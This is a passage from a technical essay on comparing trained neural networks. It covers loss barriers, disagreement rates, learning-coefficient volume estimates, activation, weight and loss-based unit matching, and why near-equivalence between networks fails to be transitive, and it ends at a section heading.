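For their own experiments, Sharma and colleagues use a looser term, calling two networks "essentially linearly connected" if alignment significantly lowers the error barrier between them. They apply it to VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where alignment lowered the barrier from around 70% to between 3% and 8%. The term suits their purpose of comparing the sizes of barriers. But a barrier of 3% to 8% is at least ten times the 0.3 points of noise calculated above, and means 300 to 800 additional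 mistakes on 10,000 images. None of these pairs would meet Frankle and colleagues' cut-off of 2%.

The two conventions also differ in that a noise threshold tests whether an experiment can detect any barrier, while "essentially connected" describes how much of the original barrier alignment removed. Alignment could reduce a pair's barrier from 70% to 8%, and the pair could still be a poor choice for someone who needs the averaged network to work as well as the originals.

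### Disagreement between equally accurate networks

Two networks with the same accuracy can make different predictions. Suppose each gets five of 100 images wrong. If both give the same wrong answers on the same five images, they never disagree. If one gets images 1 to 5 wrong and the other gets 6 to 10 wrong, they disagree on ten. In general, two classifiers with error rate e can disagree on any share of inputs from 0 to 2e.

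Researchers measure this with the disagreement rate, the share of test inputs on which two networks predict different classes. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) writes it as

D = average over test inputs x of 1[f(x, θ_A) ≠ f(x, θ_B)],

where the bracket is 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they match.

As a rule of thumb, networks trained from different seeds can be expected to disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical predictions. Two networks with 95% accuracy should then disagree on about 5% of inputs, half the maximum of 10%. This would happen if both gave the same wrong answer on 2.5% of inputs and each was wrong alone on another 2.5%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on at least 9.5% of inputs, so the rule implies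 that networks from different seeds tend to get the same inputs wrong, though far from always.

Frankle and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern in one case but not in another. They compared pairs of ResNet-20s that had been pruned, with most of their weights removed. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights but saw the training images in different orders.

| Pruned ResNet-20 pairs | Error rate | Most images they could classify differently | Images they did classify differently |
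|---|---|---|---|
| With a barrier | 11% | 2,200 | about 1,100 |
| Without a barrier (shared early training) | 8.5% | 1,700 | about 350 |

The pairs with a barrier disagreed on 11% of the 10,000 test images, the same as their error rate, while the pairs without one disagreed on 3.5%. A low barrier therefore went with more similar behaviour here.

In ordinary, unpruned networks, Frankle and colleagues found no relationship between the barrier and the number of images that the two networks classified differently. That number stayed about the same whether or not the networks had shared enough training to remove the barrier. Hepburn and colleagues found that networks in the same basin make the same mistakes more often than networks in different basins, but they counted shared mistakes rather than all disagreements, and they varied the training data. On this evidence, a low barrier isn't a reliable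 substitute for measuring disagreement.

One can also measure disagreement across a whole group of networks. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. The networks averaged about 86% accuracy, and accuracy within a pool typically varied by less than half a percentage point. The researchers kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, trying tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then counted the images on which at least two of the remaining networks disagreed.

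This is a worst-case measure, since an image counts even if only one network out of 100 disagrees with the rest. It can therefore be much higher than the disagreement rate between any two networks in the group. By the rule of thumb, two networks with 86% accuracy would disagree on about 14% of images. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, likewise concludes that disagreement may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap rather than on how many models there are.

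Apicella and colleagues also found that the number of networks within the tolerance was a poor guide to how much those networks disagreed. Varying only the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying only the order of the data, but the networks it left disagreed more.

### How the class grows with the tolerance

Training runs sample only a few of the weight settings within a tolerance, but we can also ask how much of the weight space lies within it. V(ε) is the volume of the region around a trained network's weights where the loss is at most ε above that network's own.

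The simplest case is a bowl-shaped minimum, where the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. Multiplying the tolerance ε by 100 makes the radius 10 times larger and the area 100 times larger. With d weights, the volume grows as ε^(d/2).

Neural networks usually don't have minima like this, because some changes to the weights, such as positive rescaling in ReLU networks, leave the loss the same. A minimum is degenerate when there is at least one direction in which the loss has no curvature. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, gives the general rule for small ε:

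V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a positive whole number, is its multiplicity. This λ is unrelated to the position on the line between two networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapts the idea to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. For a bowl-shaped minimum, λ is d/2 and m is 1. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows examples of degenerate minima where λ is smaller.

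Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that when m is 1, multiplying the tolerance by k multiplies the volume by k^λ. They compare the bowl, which has λ = 1, with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4. Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the bowl's area by 100, but divides the other area by only about 3. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the region shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

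### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows this has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no biases or nonlinear function. The hidden unit computes w₁x and the output is w₂w₁x. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the target output is always 0, the mean squared error is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero.

Let both weights lie between 0 and 1, so that the possible networks fill a square of area 1. A network is within tolerance ε if (w₁w₂)² ≤ ε, or equivalently if w₁w₂ ≤ s, where s = √ε. The area of this region has two parts:

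1. If w₁ is at most s, every value of w₂ is allowed. This strip has area s.
2. If w₁ is larger than s, then w₂ can be at most s/w₁. Adding up s/w₁ from w₁ = s to w₁ = 1 gives −s ln s.

The total area is s(1 − ln s). In the notation of the general rule, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The table compares this area with the one for the bowl w₁² + w₂² on the same square, where the region is a quarter disc of area πε/4.

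| Tolerance ε | Area for (w₁w₂)² | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0079 | 0.00000079 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.000079 | 710 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.0079 | 42 |

Raising the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes the bowl's area 100 times larger, but the two-weight network's area only about 6 times larger. The network's class grows more slowly, but it is already large at the tighter tolerance, where it covers more than 5% of all possible settings. Cutting the network's area by a factor of 10, from 0.33 to 0.033, takes a tolerance about 350 times smaller, while the same proportional cut for the bowl takes a tolerance 10 times smaller.

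Much of this area consists of exact duplicates. The settings (0.1, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.01) both have a product of 0.005, so they compute the same function, and positive rescaling turns one into the other. A large volume therefore doesn't by itself show that a tolerance admits networks that work differently. Reordered copies don't add to the local volume in the same way, because they usually lie far away in weight space.

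### Larger networks and tighter measures

The gap in volume between degenerate and bowl-shaped minima gets much wider with more weights. In a network with a million weights, a degenerate minimum might have a learning coefficient of 100,000, compared with 500,000 for a bowl. At a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the degenerate region is larger by a factor of 10^800,000.

For real networks, researchers have to estimate λ. The usual method starts from the trained weights and takes many small steps that combine training with random noise, while a penalty stops the weights from drifting too far. The estimate is

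(n / ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of training examples. If the surroundings are flat in many directions, wandering around costs little and the estimate is low. Furman and Lau checked it on networks with no nonlinear function, for which the exact value is known, and found that it was accurate for up to 100 million weights. In 2024, they noted that nobody had calculated an exact value for a deep network with nonlinear units. Hitchcock and Hoogland also point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that the sampling works for degenerate minima, although they too got useful estimates in tests at that scale. The method is a reasonable way to compare networks, but its results for practical networks lack an exact answer to check against.

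*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes defining the region with the KL divergence instead of the loss. The KL divergence measures how far one network's predicted probabilities are from another's and is zero only when they match. This is a stricter test than comparing losses, because two networks that make different mistakes can have the same average loss, but their KL divergence will be above zero on the inputs where their predictions differ.

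A limit on how much outputs differ doesn't limit how much hidden units differ. In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 0 for every input. Under (1, 0), the hidden unit copies its input and the second weight multiplies the result by 0, while under (0, 1) the hidden unit is always 0. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one setting into the other, and no tolerance on the outputs, however small, can separate them.

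## Three ways to decide which units correspond

To align two networks, we need a rule that pairs each unit in a layer of network A with exactly one unit in the same layer of network B. Ainsworth and colleagues set out three such rules in 2022. Activation matching pairs units that respond alike on a set of inputs. Weight matching pairs units that have similar weights. Loss-based matching searches for the pairing that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. These methods can pair the units of the same two networks differently, so whether two units count as "the same" depends on the method.

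### Activation matching

Activation matching runs both networks on the same examples and compares the activations in one layer. If z_A(x) and z_B(x) are the lists of activations on example x, the method chooses the permutation P that minimises

Σₓ ‖z_A(x) − P z_B(x)‖²,

which is the total squared difference between paired activations. Multiplying out the square gives some terms that are the same for every pairing, and others that are products of paired activations. The best pairing is therefore the one with the highest total score, where the score for pairing unit i of A with unit j of B is the sum over examples of the product of their activations.

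Choosing one entry from each row and column of a score table to make the total as large as possible is a linear assignment problem. Here is a small example:

| | Unit 1 of B | Unit 2 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | 9 | 8 |
| Unit 2 of A | 7 | 1 |

Pairing the units in order scores 9 + 1 = 10, while pairing them crosswise scores 8 + 7 = 15. The units are therefore paired crosswise, even though unit 1 of A has its highest score with unit 1 of B. Every unit also gets a partner, even a unit that resembles nothing in the other network.

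Standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve this problem exactly in polynomial time. Each layer can be solved separately, because reordering one layer's units doesn't change the activations in any other layer. Collecting the activations takes at most one pass through the training data. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried correlations as the scores, which removes the effect of how strongly each unit responds overall, and found that this worked equally well.

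### Weight matching

Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the set of permutations π, one for each hidden layer, that minimises

‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²,

the squared distance between the two networks' weights. The idea is that two first-layer units with identical incoming weights and biases compute the same thing, so units with similar weights probably belong together.

This is harder in deeper networks. The incoming weights of a second-layer unit are listed in the order of the first-layer units, so we can compare them properly only once we have paired the first layer. But the best pairing for the first layer depends partly on its outgoing weights, whose order depends on the second layer. With two hidden layers, minimising the distance is the same as maximising

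⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two tables and adding up the results. The middle term contains both permutations, so we can't choose them separately.

Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one. They therefore use an approximation:

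1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the pairings in all the other layers fixed. The score for two units is now the similarity of their incoming weights plus the similarity of their outgoing weights, so this layer is an ordinary linear assignment problem.
3. Solve it, then do the same for the other hidden layers in random order.
4. Keep going through the layers until the total score stops improving.

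This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. It always stops, but it may not find the best answer. For example, take a network with one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. The first layer's incoming weights are 1 and 2. Each second-layer unit receives input only from the first-layer unit in the same position, with weights of 5 and 3. The second layer's outgoing weights are 1 and 2. Let B be a copy of this network with the two units swapped in each hidden layer.

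| Layers of B swapped back | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| First only | 9 |
| Second only | 9 |
| Both | 44 |

Swapping both layers back recovers A exactly. But the algorithm changes one layer at a time, and either swap alone lowers the score, so the score stays at 38.

This kind of failure seems to be rare in large networks. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) shuffled the units of VGG11 and ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Weight matching put every unit back in its place in all five trials. Networks from different seeds are harder to assess because they have no known correct pairing.

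When a network has only one hidden layer, the pairing of its units doesn't depend on pairings in other layers, so an assignment algorithm finds the best pairing exactly. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses weight matching on such networks, representing each hidden unit by its incoming weights followed by its outgoing weights, a list of 2,822 numbers for one of the datasets. It then matches the units from every seed to a set of average lists, recalculating the averages after each round.

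### Loss-based matching

Loss-based matching minimises

L((θ_A + π(θ_B)) / 2),

the loss of the averaged network. We can't break this down into a table of scores, because the effect of pairing two units depends on how all the others are paired. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work either, since a permutation can't change by a small amount.

Ainsworth and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator. They keep an extra set of weights, θ̃, which can change gradually, and repeat three steps:

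1. Use the weight-matching algorithm to find the reordering of B that is closest to θ̃.
2. Average the reordered B with A and measure the loss on a batch of training examples.
3. Calculate the small change to the reordered weights that would lower this loss, and apply that change to θ̃ instead.

θ̃ starts as a copy of A's weights, so the first pairing is the one that weight matching would give. As θ̃ moves, a different reordering of B may become the closest to it. The method reorders B's weights but never changes their values.

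Peña and colleagues (2023) developed another version based on Sinkhorn's algorithm. It replaces the permutation with a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1. A row of (0.7, 0.3), for instance, matches a unit in A to a blend of two units in B. Gradient descent can adjust these numbers gradually, and the method then converts them into a permutation. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* reports that this version works poorly with residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry activations past a layer. The shortcuts force several layers to share one ordering, but the method optimises each layer's ordering independently.

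In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, the straight-through method gave the lowest barriers but required a lot of computation. Weight and activation matching performed about equally well, but weight matching was orders of magnitude faster.

### A case where the methods disagree

The following two networks each have two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. All outgoing weights are 1 and there are no biases. Suppose every input has the form (t, t), where t is positive.

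| Unit | Incoming weights | Activation on (t, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | (1, 0) | t |
| Unit 2 of A | (0, 2) | 2t |
| Unit 1 of B | (0, 1) | t |
| Unit 2 of B | (2, 0) | 2t |

Activation matching pairs the units in order, because the paired activations are then identical. Weight matching pairs them crosswise, because the squared distance between the weights is then 2, compared with 10 when the units are paired in order.

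Both pairings are reasonable. Unit 1 of A and unit 1 of B respond identically to every example in the set, but one depends on the first input and the other on the second. Unit 1 of A and unit 2 of B both depend on the first input, but with different strengths.

Loss-based matching can't choose between the two pairings, because the barrier is zero under both. On inputs (t, t), A and B both output 3t, and so does every weighted average of them under either pairing. At the midpoint, for example, the in-order pairing gives hidden units with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and the crosswise pairing gives (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5).

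On other inputs, the two networks and their averages behave differently:

| Input | A | B | Average, paired in order | Average, paired crosswise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (t, t) | 3t | 3t | 3t | 3t |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

A and B differ at (1, 0), so no pairing can make them exactly equivalent. At (1, −1), the in-order average outputs zero, although neither A nor B does.

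Activation matching gives a different answer on a wider set of inputs. If the two inputs vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average squared difference in activations is about 0.83 for the in-order pairing and 0.67 for the crosswise one, so activation matching now agrees with weight matching. The correlation version would also choose the crosswise pairing on these inputs. On the original inputs, both pairings would score the same, because all four activations are multiples of t and so are perfectly correlated.

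### What weight matching aligns

Ito and colleagues found that weight matching brings the two networks' weights only slightly closer together, though we might expect it to work by bringing them close. They tested perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 units, a VGG11 at four times the standard width and a ResNet20 at 16 times. They used the Sinkhorn version of both weight matching and loss-based matching. The barriers here are midpoint values, which is why some are negative.

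| Network and dataset | Method | Reduction in weight distance | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | Weight | 20.3% | −0.033 |
| | Activation | 15.4% | −0.020 |
| | Loss-based | 8.9% | −0.037 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | Weight | 17.9% | −0.183 |
| | Activation | 10.6% | −0.236 |
| | Loss-based | 2.9% | −0.342 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Weight | 6.6% | 0.035 |
| | Activation | 7.2% | 0.077 |
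| | Loss-based | none | 0.060 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Weight | 7.0% | 0.167 |
| | Activation | 5.5% | 0.189 |
| | Loss-based | none | 0.119 |

Reducing the distance between two networks' weights by 7% leaves them far apart. If the two weight vectors have the same norm and start out perpendicular, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to only about 0.13, where 1 means they point the same way. A 20% reduction raises it to about 0.36.

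Ito and colleagues also checked whether the networks were close enough to predict the barrier between them from the slope and curvature of the loss at each network. For ResNet20, the predicted barrier was 7.5, while the measured barrier was 0.167.

Their alternative explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight table as a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

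Each part measures how far the layer's input points along a direction v, multiplies the result by a strength s, called a singular value, and outputs it along another direction u. The directions u and v are called singular vectors. Reordering the units rearranges the entries of the singular vectors but doesn't change the singular values. Across ten networks trained from different seeds, the singular values in the hidden layers were almost identical, so the networks differed mainly in their singular vectors.

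Ito and colleagues proved that weight matching is equivalent to maximising, over all layers and all pairs of parts, the sum of

sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ × (uᵢᴬ · Puⱼᴮ) × (vᵢᴬ · P′vⱼᴮ),

where P reorders the layer's units and P′ reorders those of the layer before. The last two factors measure how well the directions agree, and the first two give more weight to strong parts. Agreement between two parts of strength 10 counts 100 times as much as agreement between two parts of strength 1.

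They measured the agreement with a score, R, which is 1 when all the singular vectors match and was close to 0 before alignment. Weight matching raised R, especially when they counted only the singular vectors whose singular values were at least 0.3 times the largest. Even then, R was at most about 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet20.

Ito and colleagues argue that partial agreement is enough because the activations reaching a hidden layer lie mainly along its strong directions, so mismatches in the weak directions have little effect on the output. They illustrate this with two 3 × 3 weight matrices whose strongest directions match. The matrices are 1.24 apart, which is large given that each has a norm of 1.65, but they give almost the same output for any input along the shared direction.

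This may also explain why wider networks are easier to connect. As width increased, a smaller share of the singular values were large, so proportionally fewer directions had to match. Agreement among these strong directions rose with width, while agreement across all directions fell. This suggests that wide networks average well despite more mismatch among their weak directions.

Activation matching produced similar barriers and a similar pattern of agreement. Ito and colleagues infer that it works for the same reason. This is plausible, but the two methods could score similarly overall while pairing different units.

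The pattern was different for loss-based matching, where R for the strong parts was 0.21 for the MNIST perceptron, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.04 for VGG11 and 0.01 for ResNet20. Its barriers were still comparable to those of the other methods, so two networks can have a low barrier without their strong directions matching. However, the ResNet20 result was less stable. In further runs, loss-based matching left average barriers of about 0.45, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for weight matching. Ito and colleagues also found that the pairings from loss-based matching worked less well when they added a third network.

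### Where weight matching breaks down

Weight and activation matching perform similarly on wide, fully trained networks, but Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching fails first outside those conditions. It couldn't align VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 before about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Suitable permutations did exist earlier, since applying the permutation found at the end of training to earlier checkpoints greatly reduced the barrier at nearly all of them.

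Weight matching also did poorly on pruned networks. The researchers repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrained. Directly aligning the pruned networks left a higher barrier than reusing the permutation from the unpruned pair.

To find out why, they deleted some of the weights before running the algorithm. Deleting the smallest weights made no difference, but deleting weights at random made the alignment worse. They concluded that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training. This makes sense because a product of two large weights adds far more to a score than a product of two small ones. Early in training, many weights are still close to their random starting values, which contain no information about which units correspond.

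The layers nearest the input could be aligned earlier than the rest, which fits previous evidence that these layers settle first. Sharma and colleagues found activation matching more robust overall, but neither method was best in every setting.

Activation matching also did better on neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene and render it from any viewpoint. Horioka and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds on each of eight scenes, aligned them, and compared the averaged network's pictures with the correct ones.

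| Alignment | Typical pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Weight matching | 0.294 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 0.199 |
| Activation matching | 0.161 |

They consider the comparison with activation matching unequal because only activation matching needs sample viewpoints. That is a fair point if the goal is to merge networks without data, but it matters less to someone who has the data and wants to know which units correspond. The experiment used only one pair of seeds, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

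### Newer methods

Horioka and colleagues think weight matching goes wrong because it fixes one-to-one pairs in one layer while the neighbouring layers may still be badly paired. Their method works from the input towards the output. It keeps a table of similarities between units, turns it into a permutation gradually over three rounds, then finishes with ordinary weight matching. On the radiance fields this took about 6 seconds, compared with 154 seconds for their weight-matching baseline, which they ran ten times with the layers in random order. Using five rounds instead of three raised the error from 0.199 to 0.228, for reasons that aren't well understood.

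*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends weight matching to transformers. It pairs units in the feed-forward layers, which resemble the layers of a perceptron, much as before. But it pairs attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, as whole blocks. Crisostomi developed a method for aligning several networks to a shared ordering instead of to one another. These methods improve or extend the search, but they still match units by how similar their weights are.

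A method from November 2026 does change it. The method builds on *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, which found that very wide networks can connect without any alignment if temperature scaling corrects the size of their outputs. The perceptrons had 8,192 units in each hidden layer. In such networks, units that share a position only by chance can be averaged successfully, so a low barrier doesn't show that paired units correspond.

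*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* looks for permutations that produce the same effect in narrower networks. It pairs units so that the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible. For each hidden layer, it minimises the average over inputs of

‖W_A P a_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a_A‖²,

where a_A and a_B are the layer's activations and W_A and W_B are the next layer's weights. The first term is small when A's next layer barely responds to B's activations, and the second is small when the reverse is true. This is a quadratic assignment problem, in which the cost of a pair depends on the other pairs in the layer, so the method solves it only approximately. Another version replaces the activations with weights and needs no data. It performed about as well in most settings.

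Suppose that A and B each have two hidden units, but all of unit 2's weights are zero in both networks. Activation and weight matching pair the two working units. The new method pairs each working unit with the other network's idle one, so the averaged network keeps both computations in separate units. Averaging halves each working unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so the output is a quarter of the sum of A's and B's outputs. In a classifier, temperature scaling can correct this.

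The method can merge networks that have learned different things. It combined a perceptron trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on separate sets of five classes. Weight matching performed poorly in these cases. These merges added the weights instead of averaging them, which stops the activations from shrinking in deeper layers.

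### Choosing a pairing for interpretation

Suppose an interpreter finds a unit in A that responds to curved edges and wants its counterpart in B. Activation matching suits this best, because it compares what the units respond to. The interpreter should use a wide range of inputs, since units that respond identically on a narrow set can differ on other inputs.

Reporting how strongly each pair is correlated also helps, because the assignment algorithm returns a full set of pairs whether the matches are good or bad. The typical correlation of 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues found is too weak to support the claim that a unit and its partner detect the same thing.

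Weight matching is more relevant to claims about how units connect. It can give some evidence that two units receive input from and send output to corresponding units. That evidence depends on the neighbouring layers being paired correctly, and most of the weights may still differ considerably after alignment. Weight matching is also a poor choice for networks that are only partly trained or heavily pruned.

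Loss-based matching is designed to optimise the performance of the averaged network, not to find counterparts, and the interpreter may have no interest in this third network. The interference-based method is even less suitable for finding counterparts, because it can put unrelated units together by design.

A sensible check is to run both activation and weight matching and compare the pairs they produce. When both methods pair the same two units, those units are the best available match in both their responses and their connections, although the match may still be weak. Pairs on which the methods disagree deserve a closer look, perhaps with more varied inputs. Disagreement may also mean that single units are the wrong things to compare, which is one reason some researchers match sparse-autoencoder latents instead.

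## Why near-equivalence does not pass from pair to pair

Alignment methods compare two networks at a time, but someone who trains ten networks from different seeds and studies one of them may want to say that the findings hold for all ten. Unlike exact equivalence, near-equivalence does not always pass from pair to pair. Network A can be nearly the same as B, and B nearly the same as C, without A being nearly the same as C.

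An equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if A is related to B, then B is related to A) and transitive (if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C). It divides a collection into classes that don't overlap. Exact equivalence between networks is such a relation. Near-equivalence is usually reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, so it doesn't sort networks into classes.

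Transitivity can fail because small differences add up, because a low barrier on one line is weak evidence about the barrier on any other, or because the pairings of units are inconsistent with one another.

### Small differences add up

Suppose networks A, B and C output 0.00, 0.04 and 0.08 on some input, and the tolerance is 0.05. A and B differ by 0.04, as do B and C, so both pairs pass. A and C differ by 0.08, so that pair fails.

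The drift has a limit when the measure is a true distance, which means that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

If each of the n steps in a chain is within a tolerance ε, the two ends are at most nε apart. To guarantee that the ends of a ten-step chain are within 0.05 of each other, each step must be within 0.005.

The disagreement rate satisfies the triangle inequality. If networks A and C predict different classes for an image, B must disagree with at least one of them, so the A–C rate can't exceed the A–B and B–C rates combined. The distance between two networks' weights under the best possible alignment also satisfies it, because reordering the units of both networks in the same way doesn't change the distance between their weights.

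The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose three two-class classifiers assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to the correct class. The divergence is 0.14 from the first to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third, but 0.51 from the first to the third, more than twice the sum of the other two.

Correlations between paired units can also weaken along a chain. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and by the triangle inequality, the angle between the ends of a chain is at most the sum of the angles at each step. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26°, so after four steps the angle could reach 103°, which is a negative correlation. Aligned units typically have a correlation of 0.4, or about 66° per step, so a unit in A and the unit in C matched to it through B may be uncorrelated. If B's unit accounts for everything they share, their correlation is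 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

### Two flat lines and a high one

The loss barrier isn't a true distance, and transitivity can fail even when the tolerance is zero. The two-weight network from earlier, with loss (w₁w₂)², shows this. Take the weight settings (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), which all output zero for every input and have zero loss. On the line from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the second weight is always zero, so the loss is too. The line from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is flat for the same reason. The direct line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through the points (1 − λ, λ), where the loss is

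(λ(1 − λ))².

This peaks at the midpoint with a value of 1/16. Reordering can't help, because the network has only one hidden unit.

No rule like "at most n times the tolerance" can hold here. If the endpoints are (10, 0) and (0, 10) instead, the lines from each to (0, 0) are still flat, but the barrier on the direct line between them is 625.

The setting (0, 0) is a hub that connects to every other solution, but many of those solutions don't connect to each other. According to the star domain conjecture, trained networks have this arrangement after reordering. If so, two ordinary networks could each have a low barrier to the hub and still have a high barrier between them.

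Similar patterns occur in trained networks. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *C²M³*, aligned three ResNet20s of twice the standard width in pairs and measured these barriers in test loss:

| Pair | Barrier |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.52 |
| b and c | 0.65 |
| a and c | 0.97 |

With any tolerance from 0.65 up to just below 0.97, a and b count as the same, and so do b and c, but a and c do not. The pair a and c also had the highest barrier when the researchers started the permutation search in two other ways. None of these barriers is close to zero, so this example applies only if the tolerance is loose.

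They found a starker case among publicly available ResNet50s trained on ImageNet. After weight matching, averaging a with b gave an accurate network, as did averaging b with c, but averaging a with c gave a poor one. They suggest that differences in the networks' training may be responsible. A good permutation for a and c may still exist that weight matching didn't find.

### Pairings that don't return to the start

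Even when every pair among networks A, B and C aligns well, the pairings may be inconsistent. If we follow a unit in A to its partner in B, then to that unit's partner in C, then back to A, we can end at a different unit from the one we started with.

Consider three networks with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. All outgoing weights are 1, and there are no biases.

| Network | Incoming weights of unit 1 | Incoming weights of unit 2 |
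|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| B | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| C | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) |

Weight matching chooses the pairing with the smaller squared distance:

| Networks | Paired in order | Paired crosswise |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 26 |
| B and C | 8 | 32 |
| A and C | 26 | 10 |

Unit 1 of A therefore corresponds to unit 1 of B, which corresponds to unit 1 of C, which corresponds to unit 2 of A. Every pairing here is the best one available, so the mismatch comes from differences between the networks, and a better search algorithm wouldn't remove it. If B and C were exact reorderings of A, and no two units in A were identical, the correct pairings would always lead each unit back to itself.

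Crisostomi and colleagues measured this effect in trained networks. They used Git Re-Basin's weight-matching algorithm to reorder network A through B and C and back to A. The resulting weights were at a distance of 41.07 from A's original weights. Starting from B and from C gave distances of 41.18 and 41.19. The returned network is a reordering of A, so it computes exactly the same function, but it lies in a different basin.

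If an interpreter labels a unit in A as a curve detector and follows the pairings from network to network back to A, the label can end up on a unit that detects something else.

Crisostomi and colleagues point out that even with only two networks, the permutation an approximate algorithm finds for matching A to B isn't guaranteed to be the inverse of the one it finds for matching B to A. The distance is symmetric, but the algorithm can stop at different permutations, partly because it goes through the layers in random order. When they changed only the random seed of the search, the accuracy of the network made by averaging one pair ranged from 60% to 67%.

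### Weak and strong connectivity

Sharma and colleagues introduced definitions in 2024 that separate claims about pairs from claims about whole groups. For a set of networks F:

- **Weak linear connectivity:** for every two networks A and B in F, there is a permutation Q(A, B) such that A and the reordered B are linearly connected. The permutation can depend on both networks.
- **Strong linear connectivity:** every network A in F has one permutation Q(A), and all the reordered networks are linearly connected to each other.

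Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. If applying Q(A) to A and Q(B) to B gives a low barrier between the two networks, then we can get the same barrier by leaving A alone and applying Q(B) followed by the inverse of Q(A) to B. Reordering both networks in the same way doesn't change the barrier between them.

Weak connectivity doesn't imply strong connectivity. Suppose networks A, B and C have two units each. A and B connect only when we pair their units in order, and so do B and C, but A and C connect only when we pair theirs crosswise. Weak connectivity holds because each pair has a permutation that works. Strong connectivity requires one ordering for each network that works for every pair. A and B would need the same ordering, and so would B and C. A and C would then have the same ordering too, which pairs their units in order and so doesn't connect them.

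If weak connectivity holds for a whole set of networks, each pair has some permutation that connects it, so the relation "some permutation connects them" is trivially transitive. This does not guarantee a consistent way to match units across the whole set.

This distinction also affects claims that two solutions share a basin. Bürgin and colleagues note that researchers widely take linear connectivity to mean this, but sharing a basin ought to be transitive. Sharma and colleagues argue that the common term "linearly connected mode" makes sense only if linear connectivity is transitive.

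Sharma and colleagues also found that the formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues is stranger than either definition. It gives each network one permutation but reorders only one network of each pair. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be any two networks in the set, and let θ₃ be the reordered copy of θ₁. Under the conjecture, θ₃ has almost no barrier with any network in the set, including θ₂ and θ₁ itself. So two straight lines with low barriers would already join θ₁ and θ₂ through θ₃, without reordering either of them. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this. They think the informal version of the conjecture, which reorders both networks, is closer to what was intended, and it can be read as either weak or strong connectivity.

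### Three connected networks with a bad average

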